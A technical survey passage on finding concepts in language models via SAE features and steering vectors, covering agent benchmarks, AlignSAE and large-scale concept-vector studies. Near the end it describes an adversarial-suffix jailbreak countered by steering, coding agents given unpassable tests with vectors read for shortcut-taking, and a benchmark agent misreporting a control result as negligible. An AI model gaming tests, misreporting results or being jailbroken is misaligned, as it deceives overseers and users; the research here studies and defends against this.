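Many concepts come in degrees, and psychologists have published ratings of hundreds of words for some of them. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, used such ratings to study whether language models connect abstract nouns, such as "justice", to the same kinds of experience as people do. When 21 models freely listed properties of each noun, no model's answers correlated with people's above 0.37, while the correlation between groups of people was above 0.9. When the models instead rated the nouns directly, the best reached 0.76, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. The models therefore seemed to have this information, so Chlapanis and colleagues searched for it among the SAE features of two Gemma 3 models.

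They began with 426 nouns that published norms associate with the senses and movement, internal states, social life or abstract content. A language model wrote ten sentences ending in each noun. They deleted the noun from each sentence and recorded how strongly each feature was active at the last remaining token, where Gemma is about to produce the noun. A feature became a candidate for a category if its median strength over the ten sentences was above zero for at least five of the category's nouns.

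For the second step, they used 751 nouns that people had rated from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and time. They put each noun into prompts that ask for its properties, measured how strongly each candidate feature activated at the end of the prompt, and correlated these activations with the ratings. The best feature reached a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 for most dimensions, but correlations were lower for space, quantity and time. On sensory dimensions, some features correlated better with the human ratings than the model's stated ratings did.

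Chance is not a plausible explanation for these correlations. Across 751 words, an unrelated feature would typically correlate at about 0.04, and even the largest of 131,072 such correlations would be only around 0.16. Knowing what the features track is harder, because things that have a colour usually also have a shape and a texture, so a feature for physical objects in general could correlate well with all the sensory ratings.

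The method also favours broad features. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a feature that is inactive on 90 per cent of the nouns cannot correlate much above 0.6, however well it orders the rest. A narrow feature that picks out only the most social words would therefore score lower than a less specific one. This fits what Chlapanis and colleagues saw when they looked up the texts that most activated their features. Some of the features were also active on words outside the dimension.

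Chlapanis and colleagues then held the best feature for each of five groups at a fixed high value while Gemma 3 4B listed properties. Social properties rose by 14.7 per cent and internal-state properties by 9.4 per cent. Properties related to the senses and movement rose by 5.3 per cent with the sensory feature and 4.7 per cent with the motor one. The magnitude feature raised verbal associations by 1.7 per cent. All the changes go in the expected direction, but the main results include no matched random control, so any disturbance to the model could have produced the smallest ones. The researchers call the steering a sanity check.

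### Letting an AI agent run the search

In all these methods, a person decides which texts to try next. In SAEScientist-Bench, a benchmark by Tan and colleagues, an AI agent decides. Each task is a search through the 131,072 features at one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, three of which appear at both layers used. The concepts include six languages, cats, job postings, weather forecasts and reports of clinical symptoms.

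The agent gets a description of the concept and a single tool. It can submit up to 64 texts of its own at a time and either retrieve the most active features or measure features it names. It can repeat this as often as it likes within an hour, and then submits one feature number. It never sees the evaluation texts and cannot try steering. Tan and colleagues tested ten agents, each a model plus the software that runs it. Each agent had three attempts at every task, for a total of 600 investigations.

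They score the submitted feature in three ways. The Rank score depends on how strongly the feature is active on positive texts compared with the rest of the dictionary:

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $r_f$ is the feature's average position when all features are sorted by strength, and $r_{\text{exp}}$ is the average position of the expert feature, which Tan and colleagues took from Neuronpedia or chose by testing candidates. A feature level with the expert's gets 100, and a more prominent one can get up to 200. The Activation score measures selectivity by rescaling the AUROC between positives and controls so that chance is 0:

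$$\text{Activation} = 100 \times \max(0,\ 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

For the Steering score, the evaluator adds the feature's direction while Gemma answers 20 ordinary instructions, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how much of the concept appears in each answer:

$$\text{Steering} = 25 \times \max(0,\ T_{\text{feature}} - T_{\text{control}})$$

$T_{\text{feature}}$ is the average rating with the feature. $T_{\text{control}}$ is the average without any intervention or with a random direction of the same length, whichever is higher. The factor of 25 stretches the range from 0 to 4 so that it ends at 100. The overall score is the mean of the Rank, Activation and Steering scores. These are the results for the expert features and six of the agents:

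| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

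The best agents score 92.91 on selectivity, close to the experts' 98.92, but only 31.47 on steering, compared with the experts' 57.75. The steering gap is at least partly due to the agents' limited evidence, since they could only measure activations, though Tan and colleagues treat it as a weakness of the agents. For real-estate listings, the expert feature has a perfect AUROC and a Steering score of 39.4, whereas a feature preferred in most of the agent runs examined has an AUROC of 0.917 and a Steering score of 90.0. Agents therefore can't identify the better steering feature from activations alone.

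Tan and colleagues also used the evaluation texts when choosing most of the expert features, so the 98.92 is not a held-out score and those features have an advantage over the agents' choices.

In the Portuguese task, the evaluation set is the eight sentences and twelve controls described above. An unrelated continuous score would separate those perfectly with probability 1 in 125,970, so about one such match would be expected in a dictionary of this size. Kimi K3 found the expert feature, 41424, after comparing Portuguese texts with translations into English, Spanish, Catalan and Galician. GPT-5.6 Sol took longer. It retrieved the 80 most active features for each of eight Portuguese passages, widened the search to 500, and settled on feature 49607, which was in none of the first eight lists. That feature separated the evaluation texts perfectly and scored 88.75 on steering, slightly above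 the expert's 85.00. Its average position was about 643, against 13 for the expert, which gives it a Rank score of

$$100 \times \frac{2 \times 13}{642.6 + 13} \approx 3.97$$

A rank of 643 is still in the top 0.5% of the dictionary, so this score is low mainly because the expert feature is so prominent.

Sol's feature is arguably the better match for text in Portuguese. It did not activate on the English description of the language, while the expert feature reached 33.67. Claude Opus 4.8 found that a French passage about Brazil drove the expert feature to 45.58. No Portuguese sentence in the evaluation set drives the expert feature above 25.4. Adding these two texts to the controls would lower its AUROC from 1.000 to 0.857 and its Activation score from 100 to 71. Kimi K3's tests missed this problem because they included an English text about Portugal, which scored zero, but none about the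 Portuguese language. Sol's feature, 49607, is also flawed, because it responds more strongly to a bare list of Portuguese words than to several of the full sentences.

In the run that Tan and colleagues compare in detail, seven of the ten agents chose Portuguese features with a Steering score of zero. Claude Opus 5 wrote the right controls but submitted its candidate even though it scored higher on the English translation of a text (4.50) than on the Portuguese version (3.81). GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with clinical symptoms. It wrote a patient history that contains no symptoms, and its candidate scored 70.25 on it, but GLM-5.2 called the response negligible in its report. The agents therefore had more trouble acting on the results than designing the tests. They were also inconsistent. Depending on the agent, all three attempts ended with the same feature in only 20 to 55 per cent of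 the tasks.

Claude Opus 5 did better with cats. It rejected feature 19127, which had a strength of 32.92 on a sentence about a sleeping cat but also 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". It chose feature 62610 instead, whose strength was at or near zero on both phrases. Assuming that Tan and colleagues' cat and Portuguese tasks use the same layer-9 dictionary, feature 19127 is probably active on all sorts of text, rather than only detecting the letters "cat" as they conclude. In their Portuguese records, Kimi K3 measured a feature with the same number and layer at 35.33 on an English text about a market and 39.75 on its Spanish translation, neither of which contains those letters. The agent was right to reject 19127, but controls containing the letters "cat" could not show what the feature responds to.

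### Splitting and absorption

All these searches look for one feature per concept, and SAEs often do not provide one. In feature splitting, the dictionary divides a concept among several narrower features. Suppose that it has four features for cats, each covering a quarter of the texts about them, and that all four are silent on everything else. Each one beats the controls on a quarter of the positives and ties with them on the rest, so its AUROC is

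$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625$$

That is an Activation score of 25, even though the four together identify every cat text. A search that ranks features individually could easily miss all four.

Relaxing the requirement to accept features that cover only some of the positives brings back chance matches. In a dictionary of 131,072 unrelated features, each active on a random 1 per cent of texts, about 6 or 7 would be active on at least three of 8 positives and on none of 8 controls. Searching for combinations makes this worse, since the dictionary contains 8.6 billion pairs.

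Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, causes a general feature to stay inactive on some inputs that fit its concept. Training encourages this because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose that a model represents a cat as the sum of an animal direction $a$ and a cat direction $c$, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs both features, each with a strength of 1, to reconstruct the activation. If the second feature instead points along $a + c$, it can reconstruct the activation equally well by itself, with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The penalty is then lower whether it counts active features (1 instead of 2) or adds up their strengths (1.41 instead of 2). The animal feature still activates on dogs and horses, but not on cats. Someone who searches for an animal feature will find it, but will notice the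 gap only if the test texts include cats.

The tax-filing task in SAEScientist-Bench contains a case that looks like absorption. The expert feature reached 32.83 on a text about itemised deductions, but only 0.90 on one about the form that extends the filing deadline, where 17,689 other features were more active. A feature that seems to specialise in particular forms reached 46.75 on that second text. These measurements do not prove absorption, because they do not show that the specialised feature was active in place of the expert feature. Still, anyone using the expert feature to find texts about tax filing would miss the second text.

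Yang and colleagues tried to measure how many features an ordinary SAE spreads each concept across. For each concept, they averaged every feature's activation over the concept's examples, scaled these averages to sum to 1, and took the exponential of their entropy. The result is 1 if only one feature is active and 100 if a hundred features are equally active. For an ordinary SAE on GPT-2, it was hundreds or thousands of features per concept. This probably overstates the spread, because the measure also counts features that are equally active for every concept, such as any that respond to the form of a question.

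### Reserving a slot for each concept

AlignSAE, a method by Yang and colleagues, tries to prevent this by assigning each concept its own feature, or slot, in advance. It uses a list of concepts and labelled examples to produce an SAE with these slots. The main test uses GPT-2, first fine-tuned on invented biographies of 1,000 people. The concepts are six relations, such as a person's birth city, university or employer. The SAE has six slots and 10,000 free features, and it reads the activation at the end of a question such as "Where did this person go to college?"

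Training has two stages. In the first, the SAE learns to reconstruct activations in the usual way. The second adds three terms to the usual reconstruction and sparsity losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\perp} + \lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$$

The alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ treats the six slots as the outputs of a classifier and penalises the SAE unless the slot for the right relation has the highest strength. The orthogonality loss $\mathcal{L}_{\perp}$ penalises correlations between slots and free features, to keep information about a relation out of the free features. The value loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ trains a small extra network to predict the answer to the question from the slots, which encourages the slots to carry information about the answer as well as the type of question.

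At layer 6, the right slot was the most active one on every ordinary test question, and on 91.2 per cent of questions with wordings absent from training. At layer 0, the figure for ordinary test questions was 23.8 per cent, not far above the 16.7 per cent expected by chance. Yang and colleagues then asked GPT-2 about one relation while adding the direction of another relation's slot, and counted a success if the model gave the correct answer for the second relation. For example, when they asked for someone's birth date and added the university slot's direction, GPT-2 had to name that person's actual university. This worked in 84.7 per cent of cases according to their results tables, although their abstract gives 94.8 per cent. Success fell to 23 per cent when they made the added direction five times as strong. At the lower strength, most of the failures were still answers of the right kind,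 such as the wrong university.

Removing the losses one at a time shows that slots can identify a relation accurately without making swaps work, and vice versa. Without the orthogonality loss, the right slot was still the most active on 68.9 per cent of newly worded questions, but only 4.6 per cent of swaps worked. Without the value loss, the slots identified the relation at about chance level, yet 72 per cent of swaps worked when applied at a much greater strength. The gap was even wider on a harder task where the model had to combine two relations, as in "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The slots were right every time, but at most 7.86 per cent of swaps worked, compared with at most about 2.7 per cent for an ordinary SAE.

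AlignSAE removes the need to search for a feature, but a successful search can show that an ordinary SAE learned a concept, such as birth cities, without being given the label. AlignSAE's training assigns each concept to a slot, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this one-to-one mapping need not reflect how GPT-2 itself represents relations. On the two-relation task, a plain linear classifier trained on the same activations also identified the relation almost perfectly. The slots' accuracy therefore shows that the information can be read from the activations, and the case for AlignSAE over a simple classifier depends on the swaps. AlignSAE also requires someone to name and label every concept first, and it becomes less reliable as the number of concepts grows. With 91 relations from the database FB15K, the most active slot was the right one on 98.7 per cent of training examples but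 75.7 per cent of new ones.

### Supervised dictionaries as a check

When a search finds no matching feature, the model may not represent the concept, or the SAE may have missed it. To distinguish these cases, one can use labelled data to build the best possible directions for the concept, then compare the SAE against them. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) does this for a task in GPT-2 Small, using earlier work that had traced how the model performs it. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe every such sentence: the name that should come next, the name that appears twice, and which of the two names comes first.

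For each value of each attribute they computed a vector, for example

$$u_{\text{next}=\text{Mary}} = \text{mean activation when the next name is Mary} - \text{overall mean}$$

and approximated any activation as the overall mean plus its three vectors. To change Mary to Alice inside the model, they subtract Mary's vector and add Alice's. They compare the resulting prediction with the one the model makes when they insert the real activation from a sentence about Alice. The supervised vectors passed these tests well, so the information is there for an SAE to find.

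An SAE may divide the same information differently, so Makelov and colleagues did not require its features to match the vectors one for one. They allowed a fixed number of changes, in the strictest case removing one feature and adding another. They chose either the features that brought the activation closest to its target or those whose activity best matched the name in question. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, to guard against the extreme case where the SAE has a separate feature for every combination of attributes. Swapping one such feature for another would change the name correctly but overwrite everything else too.

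TopK SAEs came close to the supervised vectors, especially when the procedure could use any features rather than only those that best matched the name. The features that are easiest to name are therefore not always the best ones for making a change. But Makelov and colleagues had trained these SAEs only on sentences from the task and allowed exactly three active features, one for each attribute. An earlier design with an L1 penalty did clearly worse, and worse still when trained on general web text. Even replacing the activations with full reconstructions from the SAEs trained on web text damaged the model's performance on the task. Public dictionaries use newer designs and far more data, but they are also trained on general text, so a failed search in one of them is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. The check also requires knowing which attributes matter before building the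 vectors, and Makelov and colleagues could rely on years of work on this type of sentence.

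## Building a steering vector from a written definition

A dictionary search can only return features that the SAE has learned. Someone who has a definition, an opposite and two sets of texts can also compute a vector for the concept directly from the activations. The three main ways to do this optimise different things, so the same texts can produce three quite different vectors.

### What each method optimises

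The simplest method is difference-in-means:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean activations on the two sets. Adding $v$ to every activation in the second set makes that set's mean equal to the first set's mean. The two means are also furthest apart along the direction of $v$. The calculation does not account for how widely the activations of individual texts vary around the means.

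A linear probe does take the scatter into account. It learns weights $w$ and a threshold that predict from $w \cdot h$ which set a text belongs to. The vector $w$ is the normal of the probe, meaning that it is at right angles to the boundary between the two predictions. If both sets scatter in a bell shape with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best weights are

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

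This is the difference in means turned away from directions in which texts vary a lot for other reasons.

The two-dimensional example from the first section shows why the better classifier can be the worse steering vector. Let $d_1 = (1, 0)$ stand for the concept and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ for formality. Every concept text contains $d_1$ once and no opposite text contains it, while formality varies in both sets with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Formality cancels out of the difference in means, so $v = d_1$. As a classifier, $v$ has an AUROC of only about 0.88, because formality leaks into the projection. A probe would find $w_1 = (1, -0.75)$, which formality doesn't affect, and reach an AUROC of 1. But

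$$w_1 \approx 1.56\,d_1 - 0.94\,d_2$$

so steering with $w_1$ removes 0.6 units of formality for every unit of the concept that it adds.

Difference-in-means has the opposite weakness. If the concept texts were also more formal by 0.5 on average, $v$ would become $d_1 + 0.5\,d_2$, whereas the probe could still use $w_1$. Difference-in-means therefore depends heavily on texts that differ only in the concept.

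The third method trains the vector on the model's outputs. The researcher chooses replies $y$ to prompts $x$ that show the desired behaviour, keeps the model's weights fixed, and adjusts $v$ by gradient descent to make those replies more likely:

$$\max_v \sum_{(x,\,y)} \log p(y \mid x,\ h \leftarrow h + v)$$

This optimises steering directly, but nothing in the objective keeps $v$ close to directions that occur in ordinary activations. Training can settle on any direction that changes the output, so the vector may steer well and still be useless for detecting the concept.

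### Six vectors for each personality trait

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, compared the first two methods on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They used 14 chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Olmo and Qwen families. For each trait, they had a language model write short first-person statements, such as "I like to see the best in others", and kept 500 expressing the trait and 500 expressing its opposite.

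They recorded activations using two kinds of prompt. The first asked whether a statement described the model, and they filled in "Yes" or "No" as the answer. The second was "Tell me about yourself", and they filled in the statement as the model's reply. From the yes/no activations, they built four probe vectors with different technical settings and one mean-difference vector. The sixth vector was the mean difference of the statement activations.

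To compare strengths across layers, they measured them in centroid units. The steering vector is half the difference between the two means (the centroids):

$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

A strength $\alpha$ of 1 then equals the distance from the midpoint to either mean. With vectors of length 1, the best strength in some layers might be 60,000, and a search over a few small values would miss it. Blas and colleagues instead raised $\alpha$ in whole-number steps until the output stopped being fluent. One of their rules was to stop when average fluency, scored by a classifier, fell below 95 per cent of its unsteered level.

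They then counted how often each vector had the strongest effect on two tests. A tie counted as a win for every tied vector. One test was a multiple-choice personality questionnaire. The other asked open questions about situations, such as what you would do if you saw children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog.

| | Four probe vectors (yes/no) | Mean difference (yes/no) | Mean difference (statements) |
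|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 19.1–27.7% | 28.6% | 47.3% |
| Open questions | 0.5–2.1% | 1.2% | 89.5% |

Difference-in-means does better in the last column because of the activations used to build the vector. The two methods differ little when both use yes/no activations. Probes on yes/no activations classified held-out examples perfectly in every case tested, compared with 0.6 per cent of cases for probes on statement activations. Yet the yes/no vectors rarely performed best on open questions. They may largely encode the words "Yes" and "No", which would explain both their accuracy as classifiers and their better results on the questionnaire.

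The 89.5 per cent figure is probably too high, though, because the classifier that scored the open answers during this search was trained on the same statements, so it favours any vector that makes a model write like them. Blas and colleagues acknowledge this bias and used GPT-5.1 as the judge for their final comparison, but that comparison covered only the statement vector, an established prompting method, and the two combined. The vector beat prompting in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6 to 16.4 per cent, and the combination beat both in 13. The three models in which prompting won or the vector failed are all from the Gemma 3 family.

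Trait scores mostly rose or fell nearly linearly as $\alpha$ increased, which makes the vectors convenient for controlling traits. But using centroid units doesn't guarantee that steering will be moderate. The best setting for raising openness in Gemma-3-12B was 8 units, four times the gap between the two means, which may move activations well outside the range of ordinary text.

Steering one trait also shifted the others. In people, conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. Steering reproduced these relations in 46 per cent of the cases that could be checked, and no model reproduced all of them. Either the vectors mix traits, or traits are related differently in these models than in people.

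### Choosing the token, the layer and the strength

The choice of token alone can decide whether a concept seems steerable. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested this on 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and academic experts. They compared activations on prompts that began with an instruction, such as to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, with activations on prompts that had no such instruction. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which open the assistant's turn. For Llama-3.1-8B, they built vectors from each of these tokens in turn and counted the share of concepts that they could steer:

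| Token used | Fears | Moods | Average of all five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the header | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Marker that closes the header | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen separately at each layer | 72.7% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

A researcher who used only the line break would wrongly conclude that the model has no usable direction for most fears. A failed steering attempt is therefore weak evidence against a link.

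The method in the last row uses attention, the mechanism by which a layer copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues picked the token that attended most to the instruction. They then trained the vector to predict that token's attention to the instruction in each prompt, instead of labelling every prompt that contained the instruction as a full example of the concept. This raised the success rate to about 95 per cent. Because the instruction names the concept, such a vector may represent the request to play a part as well as the part itself. This matters more for claims about detecting the concept than for steering.

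Many researchers steer at middle layers. This practice fits Llama-3.1-8B, where the tokens drew most on the instruction at layers 5 to 20 of 32. But the most promising layers were mainly early in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and late in the larger Qwen models.

Scherbakov and colleagues investigated why steering works in the middle layers of models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Each layer adds two outputs to the residual stream, one from attention and one from the MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a difference in means splits exactly into the contributions of the model's parts. In Qwen3-8B, the MLPs in layers 9 to 18 subtracted from the concept's direction at the end of the model, and from layer 19 they added to it. Steering also expressed concepts most strongly at layer 19. In the Llama and Gemma models, the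 switch came one layer after the best steering layer. Locating the switch could save researchers a search over layers, at least in models of this size.

The remaining choice is the strength. Scherbakov and colleagues set it as a fraction of the average length $\bar n$ of an activation at that layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. Stronger steering expresses the concept more clearly, but the text becomes less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. At $\alpha = 0.5$ in the best layer, 47 per cent of Qwen3-8B's replies were highly repetitive when the team steered towards a concept's opposite, compared with 1.9 per cent of Gemma's.

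Another option is to reduce the strength as the model writes. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, uses

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1 + \omega t)^k}$$

where $t$ counts the tokens written so far and $\omega$ and $k$ control how fast the push fades. In mathematics problems, a strong push at the start can make the model reason step by step, whereas the same push throughout can leave it repeating one word.

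### When a good classifier does not settle the direction

Scherbakov and colleagues applied difference-in-means on a much larger scale than earlier studies, extending a method that Sofroniew and colleagues had used for emotions. For each of 1,036 pairs of concepts and opposites, two language models wrote 1,000 stories per side in five languages and ten genres. The 2,072,000 stories cost about $500 in total. The team ran them through the base and chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged the activations over each story, excluding its first 50 tokens, and took the difference in means between the two sides.

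To find out how many stories a vector needs, they built vectors from small independent samples. With 8 stories per side, the median AUROC on held-out stories was 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model. But two vectors for the same concept, built from different samples of 8, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC was 0.985 to 0.997 and the cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.93.

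Sampling error is enough to explain these cosines. Suppose that each vector is the settled direction plus an independent error, and that the squared length of the error shrinks in proportion to the number of stories $N$. Two such vectors should then have a cosine of about

$$\frac{1}{1 + c/N}$$

where $c$ measures how much the stories vary. A cosine of 0.39 at $N = 8$ gives $c \approx 12.5$, and 0.47 gives $c \approx 9.0$. For $N = 128$ the formula then predicts 0.91 to 0.93, just as the team measured. It also implies that sampling error makes up more than half of the squared length of an 8-story vector.

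Such a vector can still classify well because its error is spread over many dimensions. Suppose the two means are 1 unit apart and stories scatter evenly over 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each. Two vectors, each built from 8 stories per side, would again have a cosine of about 0.43, and each would point about 49 degrees away from the true direction. But the means would still be 0.66 units apart along each vector, and new stories would scatter by only 0.23, giving an AUROC of about 0.98. Real stories scatter less evenly, which may be why the measured values were lower.

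Two research groups could therefore both report an accurate probe for reward hacking even if their directions were largely different. The difference matters most for steering, because adding the vector also adds its errors. *From Rebound to Remedy* used 60 pairs for each direction. With the same amount of variation, vectors from two independent sets of that size would have a cosine of about 0.83 to 0.87, although closely matched pairs should give a higher one. In the story study, the full set was split in half, with each story kept alongside its matched opposite, and the vectors from the two halves had a cosine of about 0.995.

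In all three models, the 5 per cent of concepts that needed the most stories included truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and pursuing the intended goal versus a wrong one. Similar words describe both sides of each pair, so vocabulary does less to separate them. Unfortunately, these are also the kind of concepts safety researchers most want to detect.

### How much depends on the generated stories

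A vector can be stable because every sample shares the same bias. To check this, Scherbakov and colleagues built vectors without the stories from one generator and tested them on that generator's stories. The median AUROC was at least 0.993, but the median cosine between the vectors from the two generators was about 0.87, compared with about 0.95 when they held out a language instead. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the lower cosine, because the generator comparison used more stories. Part of each vector probably reflects how the generator writes about the concept.

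The high AUROCs on stories are also weaker evidence than they seem, because any method that picks up vocabulary would do well on these texts. A classifier that used only counts of words and two-word phrases, and no activations, separated the English stories with a median AUROC of 0.986. For admitting versus hiding an error, "sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 stories on one side and in none on the other.

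The team therefore chose ten pairs, replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing", and computed the vectors again. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with their originals, and the lowest cosine was 0.78. So the vectors do not depend on a handful of words. They could still depend on vocabulary, since hundreds of less distinctive words remained and might together separate the two sides.

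Real text is a better test. The team scored 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages and kept the 128 texts with the strongest readings for each side of each pair. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then judged whether the words around the strongest readings expressed the concept. All 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example in every model, and more than 1,020 had at least 16.

That is decent evidence that the vectors work outside the stories, but not that they are reliable detectors. Only about half of the top candidates contained a confirmed passage, even though they had the strongest readings among 128,000 texts. The test also doesn't measure how many examples the vectors missed. For a broad concept such as formality, a judge might well approve many random passages, so the counts would be more informative alongside the approval rate for such passages.

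### Steering and longer tasks

For the steering test, gpt-oss-120b wrote 24 neutral prompts for each of 1,035 pairs. It also rated the steered replies from 0 to 2 for expression of the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency. The score for a reply is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent and relevant reply that expresses the concept weakly gets

$$\frac{3}{\tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}} = 1.5$$

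and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. At the best layer and strength, the averages were 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to argue that it was better than similar systems. Steered towards overclaiming, it wrote that its knowledge and intellect were "second to none".

These averages include whatever the neutral prompts would have elicited without steering, but the team also measured the gain over unsteered replies, which was positive for all three models at their best settings. A greater concern is that one model wrote the prompts, confirmed the examples in real text and judged the steering, and was given the concept's definition each time. Like any model judge, it may make the same mistakes as the story writers.

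An experiment on jailbreaks had better controls. The attack adds a string of apparently meaningless characters to a harmful request, chosen to make the model comply. The team selected the five concept directions that the string shifted most and steered the model to reverse those shifts. On a scale where 1 is a fully harmful reply, Qwen3-8B's average fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions of the same length reduced it to 0.377, so steering unrelated to any concept could account for about a third of the drop. Llama's average fell from 0.340 to 0.201, with almost no effect from random directions, and the attack rarely worked on Gemma even without steering. The selected concepts may be less specific than their names suggest. The direction for refusing to help with bioweapons was among the most strongly shifted in Qwen across a general set of harmful requests, so it may partly measure refusal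 of any kind.

Scherbakov and colleagues also read the vectors while models worked as coding agents on two tasks that no honest solution could pass. One required a function to sum 100,000 numbers in under a ten-thousandth of a second, and the other had a test that contradicted the specification. In Llama, readings for accepting shortcuts rose when the agent ran the tests and fell when it wrote code. Readings for fear drifted upwards over the episode in all three models.

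These patterns are weak evidence of temptation or growing anxiety, because the team chose the layers and token positions that gave the clearest contrast between testing and editing. With 1,036 concepts to choose from, some were likely to follow that cycle anyway. A better test would be whether the shortcut reading predicts which agents later write code that fits only the tests.

When Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing through mathematics and science questions, its readings for uncertainty moved sharply towards confidence near the end of correct attempts but not incorrect ones. However, in 63 of the 127 incorrect attempts, the model never finished reasoning or gave an answer. These attempts could account for much of the difference, because the model had not reached a conclusion to be confident about. Comparing only finished attempts would show whether the vectors can distinguish right answers from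 wrong ones.

### Rewriting a steering vector as SAE features

A difference-in-means vector comes with a definition but no account of its contents. If a researcher could rewrite it as a short sum of SAE features, the features' labels might show what the vector adds besides the intended concept. The aim is a set of coefficients $c_f$, most of them zero, such that

$$v \approx \sum_f c_f\, d_f$$

Feeding $v$ into the SAE's encoder, the obvious approach, can give badly wrong results. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes an earlier attempt in which only some of the resulting features seemed relevant to the steered behaviour.

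One reason is that the encoder learns from activations, whereas a steering vector is the difference between two activations. Suppose that ordinary activations have a projection of 10 on the encoder weights of an anger feature, and that angry text raises it to 13. The encoder learns to subtract 10, so the feature has a strength of 3 on angry text and 0 on calm text. The steering vector's projection is only 3. The encoder still subtracts 10, gets −7 and outputs 0, so the feature that explains the vector is missing from the result. The reverse error also occurs. If ordinary activations had a projection of −10 on another feature's encoder weights, the encoder would have learned to add 10, and it would give that feature a strength of 10 even if the two texts did not differ in it.

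The other reason is that feature strengths cannot be negative. A vector for anger minus calm may include the calm direction with a negative sign. The encoder cannot represent that negative component, so it drops it.

Both problems disappear if one encodes the original activations and subtracts afterwards. Let $\bar z_f^{+}$ and $\bar z_f^{-}$ be the mean strengths of feature $f$ on the two sets of texts, and $\bar e^{+}$ and $\bar e^{-}$ the means of what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear,

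$$v = \sum_f (\bar z_f^{+} - \bar z_f^{-})\, d_f + (\bar e^{+} - \bar e^{-})$$

This is exact and allows negative coefficients. However, the sum may have many terms, and the part the SAE misses may be important for steering.

Alternatively, one can keep the dictionary and replace the encoder with an algorithm that searches for a good sparse approximation, such as gradient pursuit. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind found that this reconstructs activations better than the encoder does with the same number of features. But a close fit doesn't show that the model itself combines the features the algorithm chooses. GPT-2 XL's activations have 1,600 dimensions, so a dictionary of 131,072 directions can fit almost any vector if the algorithm may use enough of them.

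In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Smith's colleagues Conmy and Nanda tried such decompositions on two existing steering vectors for GPT-2 XL. The first was the activation on the word "Anger" minus the activation on "Calm". They encoded only the "Anger" activation, which avoids both problems above, and found that the most active feature clearly responded to anger. This feature made up only 16 per cent of the total feature strength, but it steered better alone than the whole original vector. When the two worsened the model's general predictions equally, more of the outputs steered with the feature contained angry words. The word list is a crude measure, since it did not count "you're a fool" as angry.

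The second vector was the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". It had no single dominant feature. Its components included two features for weddings, one for plurals, one for the word "constantly" and several for blank spaces, present only because Conmy and Nanda had padded the prompts to equal length. When they kept only the features they could interpret, the result steered much worse than the original. Encoding both prompts and subtracting gave a vector that was worse at medium strengths and slightly better at very low or high ones.

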